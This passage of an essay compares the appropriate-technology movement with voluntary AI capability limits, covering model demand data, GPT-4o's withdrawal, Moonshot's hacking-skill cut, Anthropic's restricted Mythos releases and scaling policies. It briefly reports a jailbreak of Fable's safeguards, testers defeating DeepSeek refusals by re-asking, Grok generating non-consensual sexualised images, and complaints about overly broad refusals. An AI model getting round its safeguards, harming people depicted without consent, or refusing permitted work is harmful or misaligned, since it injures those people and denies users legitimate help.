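Some voluntary agreements do not restrict capability. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a September 2026 agreement that deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight. A company could meet such commitments and still ship the most capable model it could build.

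### Small AI for other reasons

Several writers have applied Schumacher's ideas directly to AI. In *Schumacher In The Age Of Generative AI*, Berry and Stockman (2024) use his social theory of technology to discuss generative AI. In *On the (im)possibility of sustainable artificial intelligence*, Rehak (2024) draws on "small is beautiful" to argue that people should replace very large models with tiny ones that do a single job, such as managing water use or detecting bicycles in pictures, and should use ordinary statistics wherever those would do. His reasons are that large models use a great deal of energy, water and minerals, and concentrate power in the companies that own them.

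Rehak thinks small systems would be enough for virtually all real uses of AI. That is plausible for counting bicycles but not for programming or open-ended research, where people use large models because small ones do the work badly. He supports his claim with examples of narrow tasks and does not compare large and small models across the work people do with them.

The World Bank promotes "small AI" for more practical reasons. Its *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* uses the term for affordable tools that run on everyday devices such as phones and suit local needs. For example, such a tool could identify a crop disease from a photograph without an internet connection. This might matter because only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries have internet access, compared with 93 per cent in high-income ones, and in parts of the developing world a broadband connection costs up to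 31 per cent of monthly income (figures collected in Yankittikul, *Appropriate Technology for the Digital Age*, 2025).

Chanitnat Yankittikul, a Thai diplomat, argues that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, suits developing countries because its models reportedly match OpenAI's at a fraction of the cost and with much less energy. She does not recommend small AI herself. Like Kaplinsky writing about Chinese machinery, she thinks products from a country that shares some of their problems will often suit developing countries better. Her conditions are that these countries acquire the skills to adopt and adapt the technology, and that international rules put social and environmental needs ahead of profit and rivalry between states.

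DeepSeek's models are therefore appropriate technology in much the sense that the Chinese diesel engines were, but DeepSeek tried to make them as capable as it could with the equipment it had, rather than limiting them on purpose. The models are also open-weight, so a university in Bangkok can adapt them without anyone's permission. For the same reason, DeepSeek cannot choose its users or withdraw a model later. Of the limits in this section, only filtering the training data leaves users free to adapt a model without permission, which is why O'Brien and colleagues tested it for open-weight models.

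### Whom do the limits protect?

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the buyer and the seller. Examples include the smoke from a power station that serves Bihar and the harm from a stranger's misuse of an AI model. The proposed capability limits differ a good deal in how much of their benefit goes to the person using the product.

| Limit | What the user gives up | Who benefits |
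|---|---|---|
| No independent action | Speed and the chance to delegate | The user, and anyone an agent might harm |
| Filtered training data | Help with some subjects, including legitimate work | Almost entirely other people |
| Restricted or delayed access | The newest model, for a time or altogether | Mostly other people |
| Ceiling on overall capability | Future improvements of every kind | Everyone, if it prevents a loss of control |
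| Small or local AI | Quality on difficult or varied tasks | Mostly the user, through cost, privacy and independence |

Suppose a filter makes a model slightly less useful, which costs each of its 100 million users the equivalent of $1 a year. It also prevents an expected $1 billion of harm a year, spread evenly over the world's eight billion people. The total benefit is ten times the total cost, but each user loses $1 of usefulness and gains only about 12 cents of protection. A user who switched to an unfiltered model would get the same protection as long as everyone else kept the filter. Even users who approved of the filter would therefore have a reason to switch to an unfiltered rival.

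A ceiling on AI capability has the same difficulty. Everyone might be safer if all developers stopped at some level, but one customer who buys a weaker model does not noticeably reduce the danger.

Limits on independent action are different, because an agent's mistakes often harm its owner first. A company may be glad to pay for a system that requires approval before deleting files or transferring money, even if developers haven't agreed to any limits.

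## Do people choose less capable AI when they have a choice?

Companies that build software on AI can choose between hundreds of models at very different prices and can usually switch easily, so their purchases are some of the best evidence of how much capability people want. They often pick a model weaker than the best available because it is cheaper or faster. But the models they pick keep getting stronger, and hardly anyone seems to want less capability for its own sake.

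### What software companies buy

OpenRouter is a marketplace where app developers can buy access to many AI models through a single connection. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) records how many tokens each model on OpenRouter processed per day from January to April 2025. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extends the data to December and adds records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. It measures capability with an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The index combines eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. GPT-4, the leading model for about a year, scored 0.24 on it.

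By December 2025 the best model scored more than 0.7. Yet models that scored 0.6 or less processed about 90 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens, and models that scored 0.44 or less processed half. Azure's customers, who probably include more large, established firms, also used models below the frontier for most of their work.

How much capability people bought depended on the job. The models they used for programming scored 0.51 on average and those for science 0.47, compared with 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Translation customers paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens, while customers trying to improve their search-engine rankings paid $1.40. These customers bought tools that were good enough for the work at a price that suited it, much as Schumacher would have advised.

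However, the level of capability that customers would settle for kept rising, though it stayed some distance behind the best model. The median token came from a model scoring 0.30 in January 2025 and from one scoring 0.44 in December. If developers had agreed to stop at GPT-4's level, they would have ruled out the models that handled more than half of this work, even though most of the work went to models well below the frontier.

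Falling prices have let customers move to more capable models. The cheapest model as good as GPT-4 cost about a thousand times less after two years, but the average price that customers paid per token hardly changed in 2025. A later version of the study, quoted in the newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, concluded that firms "are upgrading to more capable models as prices fall". *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that the prices of economy models halved about every 1.1 years, while flagship prices did not fall steadily. So customers have moved up even though the saving from choosing a weaker model has probably been growing.

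OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT directly, its customers are mostly young technology companies, and nearly half of its recent tokens were for programming. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes may care much less about having the most capable model.

### Switching and price

Customers adopt new models quickly. The ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60 per cent of its tokens, and none of them existed in February. Fradkin found that demand for a new model jumped immediately and settled within a few weeks.

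Much of this switching is between models from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of the previous Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new one rose, while use of rivals' models fell little. A survey cited in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) found that 66 per cent of business teams had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier in the past year, while 11 per cent had changed supplier. On Azure, just over half of firms used a single model, and most of the others gave one model more than 90 per cent of their work.

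A developer that held back an upgrade would therefore probably not lose its customers immediately, but it could lose market share over a year or two, because businesses often add a second supplier and send new work there. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that Anthropic's share of business spending on language models grew from 12 per cent in 2023 to 40 per cent in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50 to 27 per cent.

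A company can win customers without having the most capable model. In August 2025 xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a fast and cheap programming model, which soon took a large share of the tokens processed through OpenRouter from Google and Anthropic.

Studies of price seem to conflict. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that sell access to the same open-weight model. When a seller cut its price by 10 per cent, its sales rose by 11 or 12 per cent, partly because OpenRouter automatically sends many requests to cheaper sellers. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, compared different models and found that a 10 per cent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. Better models tend to cost more, which hides part of the effect of price in that comparison. Neither study measured how much capability customers would give up for a discount. Measuring that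 would require varying the prices of different models at random, as the Bihar researchers did with microgrids.

At the same score on the index, open-weight models cost about 87 per cent less than closed models, which only the developer and its partners can run. Yet open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose only from 25 per cent in January 2025 to 45 per cent in August, and fell back to 25 per cent by December. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index may not measure some abilities, or that customers worry about privacy, support and unfamiliar brands, but they did not test these explanations.

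Open-weight models seem to have done better in 2026, after they became more capable. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) said that newer ones such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and agent tasks that had brought Anthropic most of its growth. Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, it processed about as many tokens every two and a half days as OpenRouter did in all of 2025. Cloutier and colleagues also claimed that no one had done any economically valuable work with R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. That is probably an exaggeration, since DeepSeek's models handled up to 20 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens that year.

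### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which it called its most advanced model, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI gave no notice period. Users protested on social media under the hashtag #Keep4o. Altman promised the next day to bring the old model back for subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users could choose it again. These users appeared to be asking for a less capable AI.

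*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from the first days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent said they depended on it for work. Many people were also angry that OpenAI had taken away the choice. One wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why the most committed users objected but not what most users thought.

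Some of the protesters called GPT-5 unreliable for complicated work and less creative, as well as colder. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which covers a much larger set of posts, also found complaints about reduced capability and more rigid behaviour.

A technical fault may have contributed. GPT-5 combined a reasoning model with a faster, less capable one, and a program called a router chose which model answered each question (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025)). In an update that Willison reproduced, Altman said the router had broken for much of the first day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". Some people were therefore comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5's less capable model.

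OpenAI's concessions also gave subscribers more capability. According to VentureBeat, they got back o3, an older model for difficult problems. OpenAI also raised the limits on how often they could use GPT-5's reasoning.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief over a lost companion rather than a considered judgement about capability. This fits many of the posts, but not those from people who had spent months building GPT-4o into their work. One of them used it as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal "a huge blow". Altman said that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on for work had been a mistake.

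Later events also suggest that people valued GPT-4o's manner more than its limits. OpenAI made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer and let users adjust their tone. OpenAI (2026) reported in January, when it announced the retirement of its older models, that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. It withdrew the model for good in February.

That figure understates GPT-4o's popularity, because free users could not choose it, as PCMag's *OpenAI Kills GPT-4o, the Model That Praised Everyone to a Fault* pointed out. If one user in twenty had a subscription, for example, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who could choose it. The newer models were also the default, and many people never change a default. Even so, a small minority remained loyal, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported a second round of protests before OpenAI finally withdrew GPT-4o, partly over the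 newer model's colder personality.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its missing hacking skills

The protesters knew what they had lost because they had used GPT-4o every day. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. Its customers couldn't tell what they were missing in the same way, because Moonshot had never sold a version trained on that material.

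*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cut | 90.5% |

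Moonshot released a less capable K3.1 Pro than it could have, but the model was still more capable than its predecessor, K3. It solved 48 percentage points more of the tasks than K3 and would have solved 57 points more if Moonshot had not held it back, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. An attacker who moved from K3 to K3.1 Pro would still succeed more than twice as often.

Moonshot said it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models could do. By its own figures, the uncut version would have done so, but the released version did not, because DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was already better at hacking. For the same reason, the cut did little to stop a determined attacker, who could download DeepSeek's model instead.

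The cut may also be fairly easy to reverse. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot built the new model by giving K3 a good deal more training. K3 could already hack, and evaluators at NIST, the US government's standards agency, found that it beat the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks as of June 2026. Leaving hacking material out of the later training would not have erased what K3 had already learned, whereas the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* kept dangerous text out from the start.

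For ordinary work, K3.1 Pro was close to the frontier. It scored 65.7 per cent on a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2. At launch it cost half as much as Opus 5.5, and only Opus scored higher than it on Artificial Analysis's general index (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). By early December the top closed models had pulled 11 or 12 points ahead on that index.

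On 3 December, the model still led the open-weight field on the Progress Index, a separate Artificial Analysis measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how long open-weight models took to match scores closed models had already reached. K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

So a developer can cut a narrow skill and still have the best general model of its kind. But these rankings measure ability rather than sales, so they don't show whether Moonshot lost customers because of the cut. The hacking test is the only comparison Constantin reports between the cut and uncut versions, so the cut may have slightly reduced other programming skills.

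### Limits that users notice

A general limit that made Moonshot's model fail 5 per cent more tasks would affect every customer. A programmer who gave it 1,000 tasks a month would lose 50 of them. Most customers will never ask for a working exploit, so they would lose nothing if the only effect of Moonshot's actual cut is to make the model fail 9.5 per cent more hacking tasks. That cut would affect only a small group, such as security testers. A tester who spent half of 1,000 monthly tasks on exploits would lose about 48, and would have good reason to use DeepSeek's model instead.

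Refusals lie between these cases. A developer may intend to block only a few dangerous requests, but the model can also refuse harmless ones by mistake, and users see each refusal. In a January 2026 announcement, OpenAI listed "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses" among the things users wanted improved, and promised changes soon. This suggests that visible caution annoys enough people for a company to act, but OpenAI did not say in the announcement how many users complained or whether any left.

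A rule that an AI may not act on its own would be much more noticeable. *State of AI* found that people were increasingly using models for tasks with many steps and with outside tools, which is how agents work. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual revenue at more than $65 billion and attributed its growth to programming and agent tasks. Demand for agents is clearly high, though token counts exaggerate it because an agent may use thousands of tokens on steps that nobody reads. Neither source compares an agent with a chat-only version of the same model, so they cannot show how many customers would leave if a developer withdrew the ability to act.

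People do choose weaker AI when they can change their minds. ChatGPT has a setting that lets some users pick quick, light answers for easy questions and longer reasoning for difficult ones, according to OpenAI's release notes. Someone who picks the light setting saves time and gives up very little, because the stronger setting is still available. A limit set by the developer removes that option, and the #Keep4o posts show how much some users resent losing it.

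Businesses have more reason than most to want limits, since they may be liable for what an AI does with their data or their customers' money. But most of the evidence on what they buy doesn't show whether they want less capable AI. OpenAI lets large organisations and universities keep some older models for a limited period while they adjust their systems, according to *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, and most of these customers presumably intend to upgrade. Demirer and colleagues suggest that privacy and support keep firms away from cheap open-weight models, but those concerns are about who runs the model, not how much it can do. A company that wants an agent to ask before it deletes files can usually set that rule itself and still buy the most capable agent on the market.

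## Have AI developers kept to limits while rivals advanced?

Few customers want less capability, so a developer that limits a model has to keep the limit for its own reasons while rivals improve theirs. Since 2019, developers have withheld whole models for a few months and particular skills for longer. They have kept broad promises less well. Anthropic pledged to stop training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind, but dropped the pledge in 2026 before it had to act on it.

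### GPT-2

OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. According to the company's own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), it held back the others because people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or flood social media with abuse. It published the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

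OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019, but others could build similar models without its permission. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained his own copy, but he decided not to publish it after talking to OpenAI. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing to train theirs and made it available for anyone to download on 22 August, six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2.

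OpenAI gave other reasons for completing the release, including that it had found little misuse and had learned from its research partners. Those reasons may well have been sincere, though by November continuing to withhold the model would have protected little. The case is also a mild test of restraint, because OpenAI had no product to sell in 2019 and so lost no revenue by waiting, and GPT-2 proved much less dangerous than some people had feared.

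A leak can also end a staged release early. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the weights (the trained parameters). Someone leaked the weights 12 days after the service opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Who could use Mythos?

Anthropic withheld a far more valuable product in 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, but gave it only to selected partners, as Willison noted that day. The model was so good at finding flaws in software that Anthropic wanted the industry to have time to prepare. The arrangement, called Project Glasswing, included eleven named outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project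 Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and checking and repairing them had become the bottleneck.

| Date in 2026 | Who had access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations, to Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public, to Fable 5; a small group of vetted partners, to Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Nobody, to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
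| Late June | About 100 US organisations, to Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | The public again, to Fable 5 |
| November | The public, to Fable 5.2; vetted security teams and life scientists, to Mythos 5.2 |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards. When someone asked Fable about cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered instead, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explained. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that a general release would need safeguards that no developer had yet built, and that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge. It seems to have released Fable by accepting less precise safeguards. Within days it acknowledged that many users had complained that the safeguards were "overly broad".

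Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on 12 June, responded to an order to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and a second model for everyone. It believed officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. It said the method had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

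The US government first restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 American organisations, then lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. These limits are not evidence of voluntary restraint, since Anthropic objected to the controls on its models and worked to get them removed.

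Anthropic withheld Mythos-class models from the public entirely for nine weeks. It has restricted their hacking and biology skills for eight months, while letting more organisations apply for access to those skills. The narrower limit is much easier to keep, because most customers probably lose very little by using the restricted version. On a test of scientific research tasks, that version, Fable 5.2, scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

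But Anthropic has to impose the limit again on every new model, because hacking skill tends to improve along with a model's other abilities. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic's ordinary range, scored 67.6 per cent on a hacking test, compared with 61.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

### What rivals had by then

Anthropic's lead over its closest rival may have lasted only weeks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps it had ever seen, both in April 2026. It did not say that the two models were equally good.

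In June 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that two outside evaluations found it level with leading American models at investigating cyberattacks and finding flaws. Later that month, Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that such models had closed the gap, which would leave little point in restricting Mythos.

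This was premature. AISI and NIST each found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, before the jump that led it to restrict Mythos. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

### How much time does a limit buy?

One developer's limit matters most until someone else offers the same capability without that limit. Open-weight models are useful for measuring how long that takes, because once they are released, nobody can withdraw them or reliably keep safeguards on them. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

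By Raschka's measure of overall ability, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind the closed models when its weights became public, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. After each release, the gap widens until the next good open-weight model comes out, and by 3 December it had grown to 93 days. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists similar measurements in *Open-weight models*.

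| Measurement | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall | 93 days |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The groups used different tests, so small differences between their results mean little. The longer lag in hacking is more convincing because AISI and Epoch AI both found it. Even a short lag can reflect a real difference in ability. Epoch AI compared the four-month gap it found in May to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

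Adding six or seven months to the announcement of Mythos Preview gives October or early November 2026, which would have been a good forecast for overall ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, scored higher on Raschka's index than Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model available to the public. The forecast's accuracy is less certain for hacking. In October, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which matched the scores of closed models from six or seven months earlier, either around the time of Mythos Preview or shortly before. AISI had warned that open-weight developers might not repeat April's jumps on the usual schedule.

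Six months would be long enough to repair many known flaws, but Anthropic reached far fewer defenders than it wanted to. In June it thought hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced security tools, and it had admitted about 200. Repairs also give attackers information. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

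Restricting a model might also slow its imitators. According to Axios, researchers at Graphistry, one of the firms that tested GLM-5.2, suggested that Z.ai might have trained it on answers from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, a practice called distillation. Z.ai did not respond. If the researchers are right, a developer that lets few people use its best model gives rivals less to copy, and they could take longer to match a withheld model than the table suggests.

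Z.ai also showed some restraint. It delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The delay can't have lasted much more than two months, since Z.ai announced the model in August and Epoch AI counted it as open-weight by mid-October.

### What do the written policies promise?

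Restricting a finished model leaves its developer free to train the next one. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, also limited training. It required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models improved faster than it could put the necessary safety measures in place, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

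Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026 and removed the pledge. One executive told TIME that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports. Anthropic's latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the stricter measures.

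Anthropic gave up the pledge because of what it expected competitors to do. It reasoned that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do together. If a careful company paused and the others did not, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". The argument is serious, but it would excuse almost any developer that believed itself more careful than its rivals.

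It did make some conditional promises, mainly about "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled or is about to double, plausibly because of automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
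| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed those measures, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The list does not cover the case where a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is when Anthropic would lose the most by stopping. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases it has not listed, and since April the policy has stated that the company remains free to do so. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

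These promises may already matter. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones. With the threshold met, its promise to delay on its own would apply if it were clearly ahead. That would be hard to show, since Anthropic's own comparison page has Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beating Fable 5.2 on a test of business tasks.

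OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets safeguards that a high-risk model must have before release. When OpenAI revised the framework on 15 April 2025, it said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

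OpenAI's requirements are therefore firm, but the company could loosen them in response to a careless rival. Anthropic has a loose policy, which could become firm if its rivals were careful or the company had a clear lead. Neither company's policy would require it to stop if a careless rival reached the frontier. OpenAI's clause at least specifies what the company must do before it lowers its standards, though OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met those conditions.

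### How companies kept their promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting model weights from theft and labelling AI-generated pictures. None limited how capable a model could be, so they should have been easier to keep than a promise that did.

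In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

| Company | Score |
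|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The 16 companies scored about 53 per cent on average. They did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure.) All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their safety teams real authority or resources, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share confidential information with the government.

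A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company might have good security that it prefers not to describe. Other scores were generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated content, many of them because they made no audio or image models. The study also can't show whether companies did anything because of their promises, since it has no scores from before 2023. The study is better evidence that vague promises are hard to check than that companies broke them.

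A later scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, grades companies on their safety practices in general. Its December 2025 edition gave no company better than a C+.

### Could developers hold back together?

The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor. A joint limit would remove the fear of falling behind, but competitors who agree to restrict what they sell risk breaking antitrust law.

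On 18 September 2026 a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work didn't have to wait for a waiver.

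The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed on something, because American law lets each company decide for itself to sell a weaker product. Speaking in favour of regulation is not normally an antitrust offence either. But if the companies did agree, good intentions might not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers who had agreed not to compete on price argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence.

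A company that holds back alone therefore faces the least legal risk, but Anthropic says it cannot promise to do that. Shared limits like those Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November would be more likely to draw a lawsuit, unless a government imposed them.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts that month. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify that companies may, for example, compare test results or agree on outside audits. It would not have prevented September's lawsuit, because customers can sue whatever the regulators think.

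### A limit with the law behind it

The limit on AI tools that undress people in photographs has a different history. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to edit pictures of real women, and some of children, so that they appeared in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok often did so and posted the results publicly. On 9 January, X restricted the feature to paying subscribers.

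Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. Two days later X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards found that it still sometimes produced sexualised images of people who had not consented.

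The European Union then made the limit compulsory for everyone by amending its AI Act to ban such tools and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, and the European Commission says the ban has applied since 2 December. Companies that break the Act's outright bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

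This limit was easier to agree on than a ceiling on hacking skill, let alone on general capability. The victims were identifiable, a narrower tool could serve almost all the legitimate uses, and removing the feature did not make a model worse at anything else. But the amendment that introduced the ban also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. X had also faced regulators in several countries at once, and it tightened its first, weak limit within a week. A company that obeys the European ban doesn't lose European customers to a rival that lawfully offers the same feature, though small apps run from elsewhere may be harder to police.

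## How far does the comparison between the two cases hold?

The appropriate technology movement struggled for at least five reasons. Each has some counterpart in AI, though some match much more closely than others.

| Cause of trouble | In the movement | In AI | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak user demand | Families neglected stoves that did little they cared about | Customers accept weaker models to save money, but rarely want less capability | Close for broad limits, poor for narrow ones |
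| Funders' incentives | Agencies had to spend large sums, while small grants sustained unwanted devices | Investors want revenue to grow | Partial |
| Unit cost | Simple techniques were often cheaper where wages were low | Limiting a finished model saves almost nothing | Poor |
| Better alternatives | Diesel pumps and grid electricity arrived | Rivals release stronger models | Close |
| Dependence on goodwill | Funding ended when governments changed | Companies can rewrite their own policies | Close |

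Demand depends on how much of the product a limit affects. A cap on general ability would take away something customers use every day, while most buyers of Kimi K3.1 Pro have probably never noticed the limit on its hacking skills. AI companies also learn that a limit is unpopular much sooner than developers of appropriate technology learned that farmers didn't want their tools. The wheeled tool carrier received favourable reports for three decades while farmers ignored it, but within a day of removing GPT-4o, OpenAI was promising to restore it.

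The economic case for simple tools hardly carries over to AI. India's small sugar plants saved capital, which was scarce. A developer that switches off a skill has already paid to train the model and pays about as much to run it as before. Small models are cheaper, but a company that sells one alongside its best model is not limiting the capability it offers.

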